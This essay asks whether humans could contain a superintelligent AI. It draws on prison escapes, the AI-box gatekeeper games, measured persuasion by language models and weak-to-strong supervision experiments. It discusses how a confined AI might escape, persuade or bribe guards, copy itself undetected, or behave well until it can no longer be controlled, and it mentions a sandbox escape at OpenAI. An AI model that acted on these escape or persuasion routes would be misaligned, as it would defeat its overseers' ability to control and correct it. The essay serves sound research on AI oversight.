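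A listening device by another sharashka prisoner, the inventor Leon Theremin, shows how hard it can be to check a finished product. In 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador a carved wooden seal of the United States with the device hidden inside. It had no battery and transmitted only when someone outside aimed a radio signal at it. The seal hung in the ambassador's residence until the Americans discovered the device in 1952. Theremin's captors knew exactly what the device did, but the Americans were in the position of an overseer who accepts an apparently harmless product from a source with other aims.

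The sharashkas produced a great deal of useful work, but they are weak evidence that a captor can safely use a captive abler than itself. The charges against most of these prisoners were false, many wanted their country to win the war, and the police could threaten their families. A captor can learn little from them about controlling a hostile expert, because they were never hostile. The Soviet state could also reward them with release, which a developer can't offer an AI it confines because the AI might be disastrous outside.

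Ordinary prisons face a milder version of the problem whenever they put inmates to work. On 14 November 2005, two men escaped from the maximum-security Iowa State Penitentiary. They had been in a crew of twenty working into the evening in the prison's factory while the other floors were empty. Staff made several errors that night, but the late shift gave the men their opportunity, and the prison was running it to meet a deadline for an order.

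### How well did the first prison work?

Prisons learn from such failures. The Iowa Department of Corrections reported that after the Iowa escape, the penitentiary restored tower staffing to its level before 2003, when it had installed a taut-wire detection system. It also began rewriting the instructions for each guard post to fit within three pages. In England and Wales, investigators from outside the prison look into every escape. The Ministry of Justice's *Public protection* (2025) records that escapes fell from 125 in 1995–96 to 12 in 2024–25, and absconds from 956 to 57. South Carolina had 115 escapes in 1993 and none from 2021 to 2025. Neither set of figures comes with an explanation, so learning may be only part of the cause.

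In a 2010 exchange about this history on an online forum, one participant argued that the success of prisons is good news for AI containment. Prisoners often outnumber their guards, and some are smarter, yet prisons usually work. A cage can hold an intelligent creature without being intelligent itself, and engineers can test the parts of a system before they rely on the whole. Another participant replied that prisons only have to hold people of human intelligence, and don't always succeed. They argued that because nobody has confined a superintelligence, the proper comparison is with the first prison, and asked how effective it was.

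The objection is that the modern escape rate is the result of a long series of failures, each of which the rest of society survived. It doesn't depend on statistics from the first prison, which nobody kept. After the 125 escapes of 1995–96, people could still build better prisons the following year. If society could not recover from a superintelligence's first serious escape, the overseers would have to get containment right on the first attempt, whereas prison services took generations to learn it.

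Developers already have failures to study from weaker AIs, such as the one that got out of its sandbox at OpenAI. Whether those lessons carry over depends on how different the next AI is. Prisoners in 2025 were about as clever as those in 1995, so a lock that had held one generation would probably hold the next. But developers replace their AIs with more capable ones every few months. Someone in the same exchange also worried that an AI with bad intentions would have every reason to behave well until people could no longer control it, so its prison would have a perfect record until it failed.

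The participant who had defended prisons answered that the first prison for a superintelligence would look nothing like the first human prison, because anyone who can build a powerful captive can also build powerful guards. On this view, games in which a human plays the guard are the wrong test, since programmers don't test software by using human guards.

Powerful AI guards would help in the case of Vinge's house, because a captive has no extra time to prepare if its guards think as fast as it does. Machine guards also don't leave the cameras to fetch food. But Guzmán's guards failed because he could pay or frighten them, not because he could think faster than they could. AI guards would narrow the gap in ability, but the overseers would still have to judge whether the guards, as well as the captive, were loyal. If the guards came from the same training as the captive, whatever went wrong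 with its motives might have gone wrong with theirs. Weaker guards that people have more reason to trust would bring back some of the gap in ability.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Guards and prisoners are about equally able, so the record of prisons is evidence about containment when captor and captive are closely matched. Some inmates are much cleverer than some officers, but the staff as a whole have designers, investigators and centuries of accumulated practice on their side. Escape rates are low under those conditions, but we couldn't use either low or high rates to predict what would happen if the captive were far more capable than all of these people combined.

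Prison escapes are also less serious because the police usually bring escapees back. Peterson (2024) found in *Catch 'em if you can* that more than 91 per cent of 610 people who escaped from American prisons and jails were back in custody within a year. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Annual Escape Report* puts the recapture rate at 99 per cent for everyone who escaped between 1975 and 2005. But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Federal prison escapes an issue* describes a series of escapes from minimum-security federal camps in which nearly half of the escapees were still free. Even so, the 192 mistaken releases in England and Wales would be much more serious without police to find the prisoners.

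A fugitive has only one body and has to eat and sleep somewhere, and neighbours may report them. An AI that copied itself onto other computers would need hardware and electricity, which someone could in principle cut off, but its copies could run in many places at once, and the authorities would have to find them all. Prison officers detect many escapes by counting prisoners. An equivalent check could miss an AI's escape, because the original might still be running where its developers left it.

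Other differences help the overseer. All 14 escapes in England and Wales happened while staff were escorting prisoners outside the prison, but a developer can switch an AI off before moving it, though someone could still steal the file that stores it. Developers can also reset the AI and examine its internal workings, though they understand only part of what they find.

A developer's most useful advantage over a warden may be the ability to repeat a test. A developer can start the same AI from the same saved state many times and count how often it tries to leave and how often it succeeds. A warden can't do this with an inmate, who would remember an unlocked door after the first night. The counts would give the success rate per attempt, which prison statistics lack. They would be good evidence about real conditions only if the AI couldn't tell the test from a genuine chance to get out, and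 a more capable AI is likely to be better at telling them apart.

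## Could the captive talk its way out?

An AI without El Chapo's money or reputation could still talk to its guards. Since 2002, people have used a two-player game to try to find out how dangerous that is. One player acts as a boxed AI, and the other acts as a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk only by text. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI before time runs out. Otherwise, the gatekeeper wins.

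People kept telling Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers could keep an AI isolated until it had convinced them it was safe. He answered that a superintelligence would talk its keepers into freeing it, and they replied that they couldn't imagine anything it could say that would change their minds. Yudkowsky then proposed the game, offering to play the AI and to pay one of them $10 if he failed to talk his way out.

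### Rules and results

The first two games had almost no rules except secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards, many of which favour the gatekeeper. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The release has to be deliberate, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the winning words doesn't count. The gatekeeper can argue, refuse to argue, drop out of character or say no for two hours.

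Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, decides alone whether to open the box, and can't consult real friends. If the gatekeeper tests the AI or inspects its code, the AI player makes up the results.

Yudkowsky played the AI five times and won three. The last three games came about because people began offering thousands of dollars if Yudkowsky could persuade them, as Yudkowsky (2008) recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*

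| Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell, March 2002 | Gatekeeper gets $10 if the AI stays in | AI released |
| David McFadzean, July 2002 | Gatekeeper gets $20 if the AI stays in | AI released |
| Carl Shulman | Much larger stakes | AI released |
| Russell Wallace | Much larger stakes | AI kept in |
| D. Alex | Much larger stakes | AI kept in |

Yudkowsky stopped after the two losses, disliking "the person I turned into" when losing.

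Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit. Corwin had approached the opponents, whereas Yudkowsky's had volunteered. Bloom and Multicore report only that gatekeepers released both Corwin and Yudkowsky many times but not always, so Corwin's exact score is unclear. A reader commenting on Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* remembered a series, apparently Corwin's, in which all but one gatekeeper let the AI out. That would be 25 out of 26, but the reader called this memory "extremely fallible".

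Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player, lost once as the AI, then won one game as the AI and another as the gatekeeper, and soon afterwards lost two more. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were the exception, which is hard to reconcile with 25 out of 26. There is no register of all the games, so nobody can calculate an overall rate, and players may be more likely to write about a surprising result than a dull one. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss after which the gatekeeper declined to write a summary because they found the game uninteresting.

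### What a human victory proves

The argument from these games to a superintelligence goes like this.

1. A human playing a boxed AI sometimes persuades a determined gatekeeper to open the box.
2. A superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as that human.
3. So a superintelligence would sometimes persuade a determined gatekeeper too.

The second step is plausible. A superintelligence could have a few weak spots, but there is no obvious reason why persuasion should be one of them. The problem is that "sometimes" is imprecise. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample of possible guards, which they weren't, three wins in five games would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to about 95 per cent. That rate would be for one human player over two hours. A superintelligence might do at least as well under the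 same rules, but no developer has to adopt those rules.

The games are much better evidence against a guard's self-confidence. Before the second game, Yudkowsky's opponent said he couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to get him to release it. He then released Yudkowsky, a human playing the AI. Failing to think of a persuasive argument doesn't show that none exists. When a member of a mailing list asked what the games would prove, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a narrow answer in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. People were saying that nothing could convince them against their will, and he wanted to show that they were wrong. One honest defeat is enough to show that, however many other gatekeepers hold out.

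In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue from the games that above some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI, and that at a still higher level, people should be careful even with its log files. They don't say where those levels are, and the games can't establish them. But the advice makes sense as soon as guards can't be sure they would resist, whatever the success rate. The paper also notes that limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from talking its way out but make it far less useful.

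### Secrecy, players and stakes

All of this assumes that the games were genuine, and Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts. A participant in the 2011 discussion *About the AI box experiment* objected that a win shows only that somebody agreed to post a message saying the AI had won. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a gaming forum, a scientist pointed out that the two players could even be one person with two accounts.

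Outright fakery seems unlikely. The gatekeepers announced the results themselves, and they had the final word on whether the AI player had kept to the rules. Someone staging victories would also have had little reason to stage two expensive defeats.

Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts so that later critics couldn't say they would have done it differently. His reasoning has some merit, because a reader who finds a transcript unconvincing learns only that those words wouldn't have worked on them, and the AI player might have said something else to that reader. But without a transcript, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeeper seriously resisted, got bored, or let the AI out because it made a better story. A third party could check some of this in private. One commenter read the logs of Tuxedage's victory and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. At least one complete log, of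 a game between players called MileyCyrus and Dorikka, is public and listed in LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*.

The players are another weak point. Most belonged to a small online community that took the dangers of AI seriously and prided itself on following arguments where they led. Some members wondered whether this made them easier to persuade than the general public. *AI-box experiment*, an article on a wiki hostile to that community, says that Yudkowsky beat followers and lost to outsiders, but it gives no evidence that the five gatekeepers divided this way. Its stronger criticism is that the official page for the game lists the two wins of 2002 and none of the later games.

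It's less clear which way this selection biases the results. The people who guard a real superintelligence will probably work at an AI company and enjoy discussing AI, so they may resemble Yudkowsky's opponents more than they resemble a random member of the public. The commenter who half-remembered Corwin's results thought those gatekeepers came from outside the community. If so, people outside it can also be swayed by clever argument.

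A gatekeeper who opens an imaginary box gives up $10 and harms nobody. Five games are too few to show that people stop being persuadable once they have something to lose, though some readers concluded this because Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes and only one of the three with large ones. If the stakes had made no difference, there would still have been a 30 per cent chance that both small-stakes games would be among his three wins. The gatekeepers in the large-stakes games were also different, since Yudkowsky thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that he couldn't persuade them.

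Defenders of the game reply that the AI player's task is much harder than a real AI's would be. The gatekeeper has to hold out for two hours rather than a whole career, and the opponent is only human. Higher stakes also wouldn't always strengthen a guard's resolve, because a real AI might be able to cure diseases, which would give the guard more to gain from opening the box as well as more to lose. Nobody has measured how much either the possible gain or the possible loss would affect a guard's decision.

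Later games have been no more rigorous. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes another win for the AI, but the players lived together, had no money at stake and had not registered the game in advance. These games would be better called demonstrations than experiments, because they have no control group, no sampling and no fixed conditions. A participant in Byzantine Laser's thread who found the results impressive still wanted someone to run a proper study, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. Yudkowsky also called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Babcock and colleagues nevertheless write that others have "replicated" the result, which makes a few informal wins sound more rigorous than they were.

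### Measuring persuasion by AI

Researchers no longer need a human to play the AI, because they can measure how well real models persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in Science in December 2025, reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers then compared the participants' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group.

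The conversations shifted people's views by about 16 points on average when the researchers combined the methods that made a model most persuasive, and by about 26 points among people who had started out disagreeing. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. This is bad for voters, but a guard who can check the captive's claims has some protection.

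The most relevant result for the inference from human to superhuman persuasion is that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. On that trend, a model trained with a thousand times the computing power would gain about five points. Persuasion kept rising, but each extra point required far more computing power than the last. An earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues, *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), found something closer to a plateau. They tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans, and the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the difference came from whether a model could write a coherent message that stayed on the subject, which the best ones already did every time.

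So persuasion doesn't seem to rise sharply as models grow. But extending that trend to a superintelligence would be a mistake. Computing power is only a rough measure of ability. In the Science study, two releases of GPT-4o differed by about 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference presumably came from how the developers trained the model after the first, most expensive stage. A very capable AI might also find better methods of its own, and the newest models in these studies date from early 2025, several generations ago.

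In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had participants take a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. The model did better than the humans in both cases, even though wrong answers cost the quiz takers money. This removes one reason to doubt the second step of the argument, since a model well short of superintelligence beat ordinary people who were trying to persuade. The humans were paid volunteers, however, not professional negotiators or con artists.

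### From a changed opinion to an opened box

Opening the box is quite different from moving a survey slider from 40 to 56. The survey participant has no duty to resist, no training and nothing to lose. The quiz takers had something to lose, but they often didn't know the answer, so it was reasonable to listen to advice. A guard can know the right answer in advance, because the rule is to keep the box shut whatever the captive says. A guard can follow that rule even after coming to believe the captive is harmless, just as a prison officer can think an inmate is innocent and still keep the cell locked.

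People can also free a captive without changing their opinion of it, as when corrupt prison staff help a prisoner escape. And persuasion can do damage even if it doesn't last. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage in a game, no longer endorsed the decision after thinking it over, and described having gone through something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out. If Tuxedage had been a real superintelligence, it would already have been out by the time SoundLogic reconsidered.

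A compulsory delay between deciding to release an AI and doing so would help with phases like this, but it might not be enough on its own. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some participants after a month, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained. Those people had talked with a model for only about nine minutes, whereas a guard might talk with the captive every day for years.

An overseer should also look at the chance of at least one release, rather than at averages. If a guard has a one in a thousand chance of giving in during any one conversation, a survey would hardly detect it. Over a thousand conversations, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If two guards had to agree, and their lapses were independent, the chance would fall to one in a million per conversation and about 0.1 per cent over a thousand. Independence is hard to assume when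 the same captive is working on both guards, but much more plausible if the second guard never talks to the captive.

In Byzantine Laser's thread, a participant passed on a colleague's objection that many prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. No single guard has the authority to release a prisoner, and a prison can check decisions and punish disloyal staff. Yudkowsky's rules give one person sole authority, so the games are no evidence about how well a committee would do. He suggested versions with several gatekeepers but left it to others to try them.

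Yudkowsky's rules also leave out the kind of escape that Vinge imagined, in which the masters free the captive by following its advice. A gatekeeper can accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to get loose, and still win and collect the $10 by refusing every request for release.

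## How large a gap do the comparisons assume?

Humans play both the AI and its gatekeeper in the AI-box games, and most prisoners are about as capable as their guards. A superintelligence would be far more capable than its overseers, but people who compare it to a brilliant inmate, an adult among children or a human among ants assume very different gaps, usually without saying so.

### From guards to ants

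The table orders four comparisons by the size of the gap they assume. The last column gives the conclusion a listener would probably reach about whether the weaker side could contain the stronger one.

| Weaker and stronger side | What the weaker side can understand | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Guard and brilliant inmate | Almost any escape plan, once somebody explains it | Good procedures will usually hold the inmate |
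| Small child and adult | That the adult wants to leave, but few of the ways to do it | The adult will get out, unless another adult designed the lock |
| Gorilla and human | That humans can be dangerous, but not how a gun or a law works | Gorillas could not restrain humans for long |
| Ant and human | Probably not even that there is a human | The ants could not begin to try |

The answer to whether containment works changes from "usually" to "never" as the assumed gap grows, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Someone who expects a modest gap can compare us to prison guards, someone who expects a huge one can compare us to ants, and each comparison will fit what that person already expected. "We would be like ants" is itself a claim about the size of the gap, and it needs its own evidence before it can support a conclusion about containment.

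Physical ability also affects these judgements. An adult can push past a five-year-old, which a program behind a terminal can't do. Gorillas are a better test of what intelligence can achieve, because they are much stronger than humans and still ended up worse off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible*. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He was still using the comparison in December 2025, in The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

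Russell's comparison is about the fate of a species, though, and gorillas never held humanity captive. Humans got their advantage from numbers, tools and knowledge built up over many generations. One unarmed human in a pit guarded by gorillas might never get out. So the gorilla problem is a good reason to worry about machines that already operate freely in the world, but a weaker reason to expect a confined one to escape.

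A scale like this seems to need a single quantity called intelligence, which Brock and others doubt exists. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answers a similar objection from the writer Kevin Kelly. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans let them. He is right that one side can dominate another without being better at everything.

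Some people who work on the risks of AI deliberately choose comparisons that assume a very large gap. Malo Bourgon leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon defines superintelligence as AI that is better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. People may picture "Einstein, but for everything", which Bourgon thinks "kind of still undersells the gap". Bourgon thinks the gap is more like the one between an average human and a mouse or an ant.

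The definition doesn't require a gap of that size. A machine slightly better than the best specialist in every field would be better than any human at every task, and the specialists could still follow most of what it did. Bourgon expects a larger gap because humans have small working memories and process information slowly, so they are unlikely to be near the peak of what is possible. That is a fair reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't establish how large the gap would be.

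### Seven ways for humans to serve ants

Conitzer assumes the largest gap and asks what the weaker side could gain from it. In the imagined memoirs, humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, and whatever arrangement the ants have chosen works as designed. The ants' brains stay as they are, just as Conitzer assumes that people will not merge with machines. The memoirs differ in what the humans are allowed to do.

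| Memoir | What the humans may do | How it disappoints the ants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks the ants already understand, such as building bridges and fighting predators | The humans never learn about disease, and colonies collapse |
| 2 | Anything that brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters and drop them beside colonies, and some ants get eaten |
| 3 | Study whatever they like, but act only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and carry on building bridges |
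| 4 | Give the ants information, but never act | The ants learn where predators are but can't always avoid them, and can't understand infection |
| 5 | Act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and the fungus spreads |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ants' sacred things, such as the ant hill, unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants, who can never leave Earth themselves |
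| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council of humans argues about the ants' hypothetical wishes, with no way to ask them |

Most of these arrangements resemble something researchers have proposed for AI. Humans who act only in the old ways are like a system trained by copying demonstrations. Humans who may only inform the ants are like an AI that just answers questions. Conitzer's detailed example of this is the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The council resembles an AI that starts out unsure what people want and tries to infer it from their behaviour.

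The ants lack the concepts to state a good rule. They need something like "use an antifungal, but don't farm anteaters", but they don't know what an antifungal or an anteater farm is. Limiting the humans to actions that ants can understand would rule out the cure along with the farm, and allowing actions they can't understand would permit both. The humans' obedience doesn't help, because the ants can't give them a good instruction.

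The ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer suspects that people would be in the same position with a superintelligence, unable even in hindsight to know what had happened to them. In the usual stories about badly worded goals, by contrast, such as the one where a machine turns everything into paperclips, the reader can see at once what the machine's makers should have said.

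The ants might do better by judging results, since an ant can presumably tell a thriving colony from a dead one. The rule "Keep as many ants alive as possible" would permit the antifungal, but it would also permit the humans to keep billions of ants in sealed trays. To exclude the trays, the ants would need to say what else they value about their lives, including in conditions they have never imagined.

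The council tries to work out what the ants would want. It has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, and it is now considering quantum mechanics. Conitzer doubts that these questions about the ants' wishes have answers, because an ant that could understand them would be a different creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the humans' idea of what is good for ants.

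If there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them, and Conitzer thinks people could then feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. He adds in a footnote that they might not like the answer, which could be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards.

The memoir about information is the most useful one for containment because the colonies die even though the box holds perfectly. With a large enough gap, the overseer could neither understand nor approve most of what a captive could offer. However, the fungus would presumably have killed those ants even without humans around, so the arrangement leaves them no worse off and better informed about food. Conitzer allows that some of these outcomes may be acceptable if the people who settle for them admit what they are giving up.

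### Would people really be the ants?

Many talented researchers work on the methods criticised in the memoirs. Conitzer suggests this may be because they assume a smaller gap, perhaps without realising it, and he considers several kinds of AI they could have in mind.

In the mildest case, which Conitzer calls "not much further to go", the AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with effort and help. This might be the case if human intelligence is already near a local peak, but Conitzer finds that implausible given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that human understanding can keep growing through language, culture and help from AI. That would be enough only if humans could eventually understand everything important, and he doesn't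 see how anyone could be confident of that. As evidence against it, he cites quantum physics, which people still have no good intuitive grasp of after a century.

Quantum physics seems to me a weaker counterexample than Conitzer suggests.

Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict experiments very precisely, and engineers use it to design lasers and transistors. Unlike ants, people can write down, teach and calculate with ideas they can't picture.

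Bourgon's own historical example also shows the difference between lacking knowledge and lacking ability. People who had never seen a gun might reasonably have judged that they could overpower a single boatload of the first Europeans to arrive with guns. They could not have known about the weapons, but they were as intelligent as the sailors and could learn to use guns, which an ant could never be taught to do. However, learning takes time, and it comes too late for anyone who loses everything in the first encounter.

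Unlike ants, people can also suspect that they are out of their depth, ask for an explanation, and refuse a plan they don't understand. But if the explanation comes from the captive, an overseer who follows every word may still not know what it leaves out. An overseer could also be able to understand the material but lack the time to go through it, for example with a million lines of code to check by Friday. Language and science therefore make people a good deal less like ants than the memoirs suggest, but mainly when people have time to learn and some way of checking what they are told.

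Conitzer finds it more realistic that an AI would far surpass people in some ways and not in others. It might release an organism that killed everyone, even if it could not keep itself running for more than a year afterwards. An overseer could exploit such an AI's weaknesses, but an overseer who mistook them for general stupidity might leave open a channel that the AI could use to do harm.

Another possibility is shallow imitation, in which an AI copies people extremely well with little understanding. It could still be dangerous because of its speed and scale, or because it gradually damaged something society depends on. Conitzer isn't sure this is separate from special abilities, and thinks the two may lie on a spectrum.

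Conitzer also considers an AI that is not superintelligent but could build one that is. People might hope it would help with the larger problem, but it would probably know as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligence. Finally, an AI might surpass people intellectually without knowing what it is like to be human, so they could still teach it something. He admits that the ant comparison is strained here, because humans do have experiences of their own.

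### A gap built in the laboratory

Researchers can have a small AI model supervise the training of a large one, an experiment they couldn't run with ants and humans. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
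2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so weak supervision recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly, including its errors, would score 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score because a large model may already know how to do the task, so the labels would only need to indicate which task it is.

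On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, while those with a teacher closer to their own level could recover more than 40 per cent. Training models of intermediate size first, with each teaching the next larger one, helped with chess but did little for the language questions.

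Students did worst at predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. They usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the gap was small. This is discouraging because, of the three tasks, this one is closest to an overseer's job of conveying what people want.

Burns and colleagues name two disanalogies that could make their results too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so a human supervisor's errors may be easier for them to copy than a small model's errors were for these students. Second, the students had been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included versions of many of the test tasks. Superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text and could be harder to draw out. To check how much such differences matter, Burns and colleagues suggest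 having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, which would turn the child-overseer analogy into an experiment.

The students also differed from prisoners in that they were not trying to escape. PGR measures how accurately they answered, so a high score would show that a weak teacher can bring out a strong model's abilities. That task is closer to Conitzer's problem with the ants than to a guard's problem with an inmate.

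### Later experiments

Later work has confirmed that the size of the gap matters, though not in a simple way. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size, but also when the student was bigger. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), ordinary training on a dataset of Amazon reviews recovered 11 to 50 per cent of the gap, depending on the models, when the test data differed from the training data. A new method that used several weak teachers recovered 54 to 86 per cent. With some other methods, the student ended up worse than its teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) still described weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap.

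Some newer results are much closer to the ceiling. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of a teacher's labels was correct from the teacher's internal activity, and kept only the labels that scored highest. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life, training on the labels kept from a teacher with 53 per cent accuracy raised a much larger student's accuracy from 79.4 to 87.1 per cent, compared with 87.0 per cent when the student was trained on correct answers.

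The student in that example was far better than its teacher before training, and would have scored a PGR of 0.78 without learning anything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the untrained student's level, so their figures cannot be compared with those of Burns and colleagues. Their method also needs correct answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. An overseer would have the fewest such answers where the captive was furthest ahead.

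Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which they had used to develop it. But the researchers found no statistically significant improvement when they tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems.

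The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. A PGR of 0.97 therefore reflects much more than the weak teacher's labels, and nobody would have such a server for questions that only a superintelligence could answer. The experiment also put humans in charge of agents that outperformed them at this one task. In the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. That supports the hope that people can oversee work they could not have done themselves. But the team also expects that if developers reward the agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

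Some researchers have dropped the weak teacher altogether. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label examples by looking for a set of answers that were consistent and easy to predict from one another. One test was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Human labellers were right 60 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, as good as when it had learned from correct answers. But the model did no better than chance on a task designed to defeat the method, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, because it had no way to discover this preference. Conitzer's council has the same difficulty, because it can't deduce what an ant happens to like from any amount of physics.

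So an overseer has to supply some information, and the accuracy of the supervision is a poor guide to its usefulness. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student absorbs some of its supervisors' errors and filters out others. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also show that even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal which supervisor to trust more, but a limited number of correct answers can settle the choice.

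People could train a model on answers to easier questions and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this approach, alongside methods that use no labels, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They made the tests harder by adding features more noticeable to the model than truth, by training on examples that were nearly all of one kind, and by including questions with no factual answer. No technique coped reliably with any of these three changes. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of them, picked at random. Many methods did worse because they partly tracked the agreement instead of the mathematics. An overseer who relied on such a method could end up with a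 very capable model that repeats the overseer's mistakes.

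## Does greater intelligence always overcome a constraint?

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, describes cases in which the more intelligent side fails, such as a person who can't get a cat into a box. These cases challenge the idea, suggested by comparisons with ants and gorillas, that a much greater mind will always get its way. Cegłowski was arguing against the fear of superintelligence in general, but his examples also matter for containment, because a superintelligent AI may likewise fail to escape.

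### Two cats and some emus

Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking can study the cat and predict some of its behaviour, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI would start without a body and would have to persuade people to give it what it wanted. He adds that if the AI is far enough beyond human intelligence, it may be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like a cat.

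Albert Einstein, unlike Hawking, could pick the cat up. But he would be using muscle rather than intelligence, and the cat could put up a good fight, so even an AI with a body might struggle to control people. The emu example extends the argument to organised groups with weapons. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus to help struggling farmers, but the birds scattered and the campaign failed. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the Hawking example.

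The obvious reply is that people put cats into carriers every day. They use food, a towel or a closed door, and they plan the trip before the cat knows about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) adds that Einstein could have trained the cat with rewards, given enough time. Anyone with an internet connection can also hire somebody to catch it. And people are easier than cats to influence through text, because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning.

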